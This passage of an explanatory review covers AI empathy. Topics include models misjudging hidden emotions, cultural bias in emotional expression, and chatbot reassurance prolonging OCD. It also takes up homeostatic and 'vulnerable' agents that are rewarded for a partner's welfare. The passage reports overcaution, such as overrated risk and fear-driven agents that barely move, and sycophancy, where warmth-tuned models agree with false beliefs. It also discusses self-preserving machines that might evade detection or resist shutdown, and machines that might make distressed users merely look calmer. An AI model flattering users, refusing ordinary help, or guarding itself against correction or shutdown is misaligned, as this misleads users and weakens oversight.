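A model can also reply badly because it misreads what someone feels. All nine models were worse at recognising hidden emotions than obvious ones, and none got more than 38% of the hidden ones right in English. In one scene, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most of the models thought the junior felt aggrieved, but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. A model that makes this mistake will console someone who is fed up and wants to push back. The models in CAREBench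 similarly missed much of the narrators' anger and disgust.

Several models also overestimated how much danger a person was in. A user who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday got an elevated risk rating. Missing a real crisis would be worse, but someone who mentions an ordinary bad week and gets a crisis line number in reply may not confide in the assistant again.

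### Whose manners the models have learned

Cultures differ in what they consider a fitting expression of emotion, and models do not reliably follow these differences. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) started from a survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express "engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than "disengaging" ones, such as pride and anger. European Americans said the opposite.

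Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered the survey in the role of a member of each group. All six expressed engaging emotions more strongly in both roles, so they were wrong about European Americans, a group their training text presumably covers well. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The researchers wrote the questions for the Latin American roles in Spanish, but the answers came closer to those of real Latin Americans when the questions were in English.

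These were ratings in an assumed role, not replies to upset people, so they show only what a model expects people to express. But those expectations could affect its advice. If a man in Ohio asks how to answer a brother who has insulted him, a model that expects friendliness and guilt might help him smooth things over, even though both brothers would think it normal for him to say he is angry.

### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

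Some developers train their models to sound warmer, which can make them less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect on five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style and fine-tuned each model on the results. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), prints the rewriting instructions, which asked for empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend but also told GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail.

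The warmer models nevertheless made more mistakes. On questions without personal context, the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia.

The researchers then added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. It was 11 points when they stated a false belief, and 12.1 when they expressed both an emotion and a false belief.

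Fine-tuning by itself did not cause the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Most of the warm models also scored as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would not notice the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

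Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the human habit of softening the truth or telling white lies to spare someone's feelings. Because of this habit, text that sounds warm may also tend to avoid contradiction. If this is the cause, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, might help. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. But companies that build companion apps often fine-tune existing models in a similar way.

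The experiment covered sadness, anger and happiness, but not fear, which may work differently. Agreeing with a sad person's false belief can feel kind, but agreeing with the passenger that her plane is about to crash would frighten her more. A warm model might instead be more likely to tell frightened users that a real danger is nothing to worry about. If someone has taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and nervously asks whether that is all right, the model should say that it is not.

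### Reassurance that keeps a fear alive

Even true reassurance can harm a person who keeps asking for it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive, distressing thoughts called obsessions and try to relieve the distress with compulsions, such as washing, checking or asking others for reassurance. The International OCD Foundation's *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026) gives the example of someone finding creative ways to ask ChatGPT whether they might be responsible for spreading a virus.

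Suppose a man touched a hospital door handle and fears that he has carried an infection home to his daughter. He asks an assistant, which truthfully says that the risk is very small. He feels better for ten minutes, then remembers that he also touched her lunch box and asks again. Each answer brings relief, which makes him more likely to ask the next time, and he never finds out that the doubt would have faded without an answer. The standard therapy therefore has patients face what they fear without carrying out the compulsion. Family members who keep giving reassurance tend to make the disorder worse.

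In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) looked for this pattern in 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI. Thirty-one described compulsions that involved AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or having it make decisions. Some writers had turned to ChatGPT to stop pestering their families, and one thought their friends now believed they were better. Another had felt more anxious since starting to use it and wondered whether it was the reason. But one writer said AI reassurance always helped to end a spiral, and another said ChatGPT had eventually refused to keep answering.

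This is weak evidence that chatbots prolong OCD. Barkhuff classified the posts alone, did not sample them randomly, and did not measure whether anyone's symptoms got worse. None of the posts about reassurance that Barkhuff quotes is about contamination. The reason to worry about contamination fears is mainly what clinicians know about reassurance from people, and it is reasonable to expect reassurance from a machine to work similarly.

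Reassurance from a chatbot might even be worse than reassurance from a friend. Wang (2026), a student thesis, points out that a friend may eventually say they have already answered the question, while a chatbot will keep answering. Ong sees this constant availability as an advantage. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he says he can text an AI system at two in the morning and it will stay with him for as long as he needs. Shame may add to the problem, since a study cited by the International OCD Foundation suggests that people are more likely to seek reassurance online when they feel ashamed or fear judgment. The people most drawn to a chatbot may therefore be those whose friends know least about what is going on.

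Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer a question that someone keeps repeating, or pause a conversation that has lasted for hours. A chatbot might then tell the father that the doubt sounds hard to bear, that he has asked about it several times today, and that another answer would probably not settle it for long. It is hard to know when to do this, because his first question looks like any sensible question about hygiene, many people with OCD have no diagnosis to mention, and he can always open a new conversation.

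An assistant could predict the father's feelings perfectly and still choose the wrong reply if it considered only the next ten minutes. Experiments that collect ratings straight after a single reply also miss later effects, so their raters would probably judge a fifth round of reassurance more compassionate than a gentle refusal.

### Does empathy need feeling or effort?

Some critics think that AI replies would lack something important even if they were accurate, well judged and good for the recipient. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that empathy is valuable partly because it takes time and effort. A friend who stays up to listen gives up sleep, which shows that the other person matters to her. An AI system gives up nothing to reply, and anyone else who typed the same words could have received the same reply. The philosophers Carlos Montemayor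 and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern make a related argument that patients need carers who are emotionally engaged with them, and that AI could not meet this need even with better technology.

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom, examines where empathic AI might help and where it might do harm. In their view, whether a person feels cared for and comforted matters more than whether the empathy is real. People avoid empathising because it is tiring, and carers burn out. An AI system does not tire, and it is available to people who have nobody else to talk to.

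This dispute is partly about how to define empathy. Under Quesque and colleagues' definition, a system that feels nothing has no empathy, however highly people rate its replies in experiments.

Perry's claim about effort is easier to test, and the results are mixed. Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort they thought each reply had taken. The more effort participants perceived, the more empathic they found the reply and the more heard they felt, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies. This supports Perry, but in all four studies participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. They may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the AI replies, or they may not have considered that the replies took the machine no effort.

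However, the human replies came from strangers who were paid or working as research assistants, so their effort is little evidence of how much they cared about the recipient. Perry's argument is most convincing for friends and family, and a fair test would compare an AI reply with a message from someone who knows the recipient. Some people in Rubin's studies waited for a human who would read their words but not reply. They are better evidence for Perry's argument, since all they could gain was another person's attention.

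Experiments could also settle whether comfort from AI helps people in the long run. Researchers could randomly give some lonely or anxious people an AI companion for six months, then compare their anxiety and friendships with those of the people who didn't get one. Inzlicht's position would be harder to defend if the companion soothed people every evening but left them more isolated, and Perry's critics would have a stronger case if users ended up calmer and saw their friends as often as before.

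*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* compares AI empathy to a placebo and argues that clear benefits may not be enough to justify using it. A doctor who gives a patient sugar pills and calls them medicine may relieve the pain, but many people would still think the doctor has wronged the patient. An assistant can avoid the deception by saying plainly that it is an AI system, though Rubin's results suggest its expressions of care will then comfort people less. The frightened passenger and the people who design the assistant may disagree about how much comfort is worth giving up for that honesty, because the answer depends on their values.

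## Agents given bodily signals or needs of their own

Perry objects to AI empathy because a machine gives up nothing to provide it. Some researchers want to build a machine that would have something to lose because it could run short of energy or be damaged. They expect it to treat people better than a machine with nothing at stake, but their experiments barely test whether it would also understand people better.

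### The argument for vulnerable machines

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and their colleagues argued in *Science Robotics* that current work on artificial empathy could produce antisocial robots. Developers train machines to recognise emotions and reply sympathetically, which is cognitive empathy at best. A machine that detects someone's pain but isn't troubled by it has no inner check on hurting them, much like a person with psychopathy. They proposed making the machine vulnerable, so that it can be harmed, and tying its condition to other people's. Damasio, quoted by Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, said it must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself."

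Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed a vulnerable, intelligent machine with the goal of keeping itself intact. Living things do this through homeostasis, which keeps temperature, energy and other bodily states within safe limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot made of soft material with embedded sensors could detect a cut in its skin and start a repair. Neural networks would connect such internal signals, the robot's equivalent of feelings, with what it sees and hears.

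Damasio's confidence in feelings comes partly from a patient, Elliot, whose case Nerantzi (2025) describes in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*. A brain tumour and surgery left Elliot emotionally numb and barely able to make trivial decisions, such as choosing a doctor's appointment. Damasio thought Elliot could no longer assign different values to different options. Elliot's case is a good reason to think people need feelings to decide, but a programmer can give a machine values directly.

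In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a small part of the proposal. They built a network that identified handwritten digits, and the digits could speed up or slow down its learning. This helped the network adapt when the correct labels changed over time. The experiment supports the claim that needs can make a machine more adaptable, but it did not test whether they help a machine understand people.

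Crable describes a software version, for which Damasio has a US patent. Some of the program's variables would represent its "health", and undesired actions would disrupt them. Somebody would still have to decide in advance which actions are undesired, even though the researchers turned to vulnerability partly because nobody can foresee every decision a flexible machine will make.

A machine also probably doesn't need feelings to restrain it from harming people. S.M. feels very little fear and has never been convicted of a crime. Claude has no body to protect but strongly prefers formatting tables to helping with fraud, though the functional emotions it acquired from text may contribute to that preference. Nerantzi goes further than Damasio's group and holds that understanding what it means to harm someone requires experience of pain. The people born without pain count against this claim,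 since they judged pain in faces about as well as anyone else. Andrew Ortony and his co-authors, whom Nerantzi quotes, think giving machines emotions would be pointless. They want a machine that can predict and explain people's emotions.

### Borrowing a driver's pulse

Researchers can also give an agent a danger signal copied from people. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) had four people each drive a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse in the finger gets smaller. One driver's pulse began to shrink before the car hit a wall. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view of the maze. Its typical error on unseen parts of the recordings was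 between 0.10 and 0.19, much smaller than that of random guesses.

They then trained an artificial driver by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that bring rewards. The ordinary reward, r, depended on the task, such as driving fast, and a crash cost 10 points and ended the run. A second reward, r̃, was the network's prediction of a human driver's pulse, so it was low where a person would be tense. The agent received a mixture of the two:

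r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the predicted pulse counts, to 1, where only the task counts. Suppose taking a bend fast scores 0.8 for speed and has a predicted pulse of 0.2, while taking it slowly scores 0.5 and has a predicted pulse of 0.7. If λ is 1, the agent should go fast. If λ is 0.25, the fast option is worth 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 and the slow one 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.65, so the agent should slow down.

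McDuff and Kapoor tested agents on driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. In all three tasks, agents with a suitable mixture of the two rewards learned faster than agents with either reward alone, and intermediate weights such as 0.25 worked best. A crash comes too late to show which action caused it, but the predicted pulse shrinks as the car approaches the wall. The pulse reward also worked better than one based only on the distance to the wall, possibly because it reflected other dangers, such as turning at high speed.

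The agent became more cautious, but it learned nothing about people from having the signal. The network had already learned from the drivers' pulses what makes them tense, and the agent got its substitute for fear from the network. McDuff and Kapoor say they used the pulse only as a sign of risky situations and were not trying to model biology. One could test whether such a signal improves understanding by giving two agents the same records of human drivers, adding the danger signal to only one agent's reward, and having both predict when a new driver will become tense.

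A more recent project, *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), uses brain activity instead of the pulse. A network predicts from pictures of the road how a person's brain would respond, and this prediction becomes part of a driving agent's reward. Again, the agent is trained on a prediction about people, without a test of whether this improves its predictions.

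### Seeing hunger and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, gave simulated agents a need for energy and examined when one would help another. They based the simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh to a neighbour who had none. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent goes hungry for ten steps.

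The agent with the food earns a reward for reducing its *drive*, a measure of how far it is from the state it needs. Its drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low. The researchers compared four versions of this agent.

| Version | Can it see the partner's energy? | Does its own drive depend on the partner's energy? | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely pass food |
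| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely pass food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Pass food often, without regard to when the partner needs it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Pass food more selectively, when the partner is hungry |

In the affective and full versions, the agent's drive includes half of its partner's:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. If the agent eats, its own drive will be 0.05. If it passes the food, its energy may drop, so its own drive will average about 0.35. An agent that only sees its partner's hunger therefore does better to eat. A coupled agent also counts half of its partner's drive, which is 3.00 if the agent eats. Its total drive is then 1.55 if it eats, but averages 0.37 if it passes the food.

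Coupled agents also helped when they had to carry the food along a track, and when both agents roamed a field where an injury could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Agents that could only see their partner's energy did not help in either setting.

The design of the first experiment guaranteed that the cognitive version would fail. Yoshida and Man's analysis shows that eating is always the best choice for an uncoupled agent, so seeing the partner's hunger could not have given it a reason to share. The result therefore does not show that knowing about someone's need can never lead to helping. Adding half of the partner's drive to the agent's own also amounts to rewarding the agent for its partner's welfare, and a programmer could do that without giving the agent any needs.

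Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a smaller agent that follows hand-written rules and does not learn. The agent predicts how each possible plan would affect its own internal state and picks the best one. In a one-step version of the food problem, it switched from eating the food to passing it when its partner's shortfall counted about 0.91 times as much as its own. It stopped helping when Sanyal removed the coupling or gave it a false reading of its partner's energy.

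Sanyal argues that this coupling is more than a reward for the partner's welfare under another name, because the partner's need first changes the agent's internal state and only then affects its choice. But the difference is small, because one of the four quantities that determine a plan's score is the combined distress of the agent and its partner, so a hungrier partner lowers the score directly.

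### Reading a partner from one's own case

In these experiments, the agent received its partner's energy level directly. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) instead made the agent infer that level from the partner's outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed formula calculates from the partner's energy. Both agents use the same formula, much as members of a species share facial expressions. The agent has access to its own energy and expression, so it can learn to infer its energy from its expression, and it then applies the same method to its partner.

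This is close to what simulation theory describes, since the agent uses its own state as a model for another's. Having the state also helps the agent learn, because it gets a correctly labelled example every time its own energy changes. An agent without energy needs would have to learn from someone else what each expression means.

On the track, runs by fully coupled agents lasted 2,812 steps on average if the agent had learned to read expressions and 1,182 if it had not. Agents that had learned to read expressions but were not coupled lasted only 342 steps. These uncoupled agents resembled the people with psychopathic traits who recognised a victim's fear in the rock-throwing stories but gave it little weight. So having needs helped the agent read its partner, and the coupling gave it a reason to act on what it read.

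The method depends on the two agents expressing themselves in the same way. A robot's signs of a low battery have little in common with a human's signs of hunger, and even less with signs of disgust. A robot that assumed people's signs worked like its own would make an extreme version of the egocentric errors that simulation theory predicts. Yoshida and Man did not test a partner that expressed itself by a different formula.

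*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes a broader argument that faces the same difficulty. It proposes that vulnerable agents could come to treat "similarly embodied agents" as part of themselves. People and robots are not similarly embodied, so a robot might come to care about other robots before it cared about people.

### Too much fear

An agent with a danger signal can become too cautious to be useful. When McDuff and Kapoor gave the task too little weight in their combined reward, the car stayed safe by barely moving. Sanchez, Sahin and Ororbia (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, built an agent that learned to fear and avoid situations that would end its run. Changing the threshold for its fear produced a range of behaviours that they compare to generalised anxiety disorder. In a simulation in *The Irrational Machine*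 (2025), an agent with a bad memory of a short corridor keeps taking a long detour around it. The paper describes this as a kind of phobia.

People usually reply that designers can adjust the signal. McDuff and Kapoor also tried letting it fade, so that the pulse made up the whole reward in the first run, half in the second and 1% by the hundredth. The car then went longer without crashing than it did with a fixed λ of 0.25. Fear can evidently help a beginner and become less important with practice, at least in a maze that stays the same. In a changing environment, the signal might already have faded when a new danger appears.

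*A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation* (Usai and Rizzo, 2025) describes a robot controller designed for unfamiliar surroundings. The controller imitates the brain's "low road", a fast route that carries signs of danger to the amygdala. In people, a slower route through the cortex can correct a false alarm, and a robot with a fast fear response would need a similar way to correct its own.

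Even if an agent's fear is well adjusted, it might be unhelpful around frightened people. AlphaGalileo's *‘Breathing’ robots reveal how fear spreads through touch* reports that psychologists in Amsterdam and British Columbia found that people can catch fear from a robot that breathes as if it were scared.

### Self-protection and suffering

A machine that acts to preserve itself might put its own survival before people's safety. Man and Damasio acknowledge this danger and propose giving robots two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". In the food experiments, agents with needs but no coupling let their partners starve, which shows why the second rule matters.

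Coupling does not remove the conflict either. In Yoshida and Man's formula, the agent's own need counts twice as much as its partner's. If both are hungry, eating leaves a total drive of 1.55 and passing the food leaves 3.02, so the agent eats first. That is reasonable if more food is coming, but worrying in a care robot whose battery is failing. When Sanyal increased the energy required in a task where the agent had to carry food to its partner, the agent did not help at any coupling strength tested.

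Crable also rejects controlling AI by threatening to shut it down, since a threatened system might learn to evade detection. But a machine built to protect its own existence could have the same motive to evade detection without any threat. Man and Damasio could reply that a machine with enough empathy would accept being shut down for people's sake, though no experiment covered here tests this.

A coupled machine might also improve its own condition in ways that help no one. Inzlicht and colleagues point out that people tend to avoid empathising with strangers. A machine whose condition got worse whenever it met a distressed user could avoid such users too, or make them look calmer for a while. If it were coupled to the visible distress of the father with OCD, it would have a reason to keep reassuring him. The simulated agents could not avoid their partners, and their partners always needed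 food.

If a machine really felt fear or hunger, its designers would be making something that can suffer and putting it to work for people. Man and Damasio's conclusion, quoted by Nerdist, may partly answer this concern. They think robots could behave better by acting as if they had feelings, "even if they would never achieve full-blown inner experience".

If that is right, designers could get the benefits without creating anything that suffers. But the benefits would then come from how the machine's goals are arranged, so designers might get them by rewarding it for people's welfare, without making it fear its own destruction. If real feeling is essential, as Nerantzi's view of harm implies, a machine that shared people's distress would suffer too, and its designers would have to justify that suffering.
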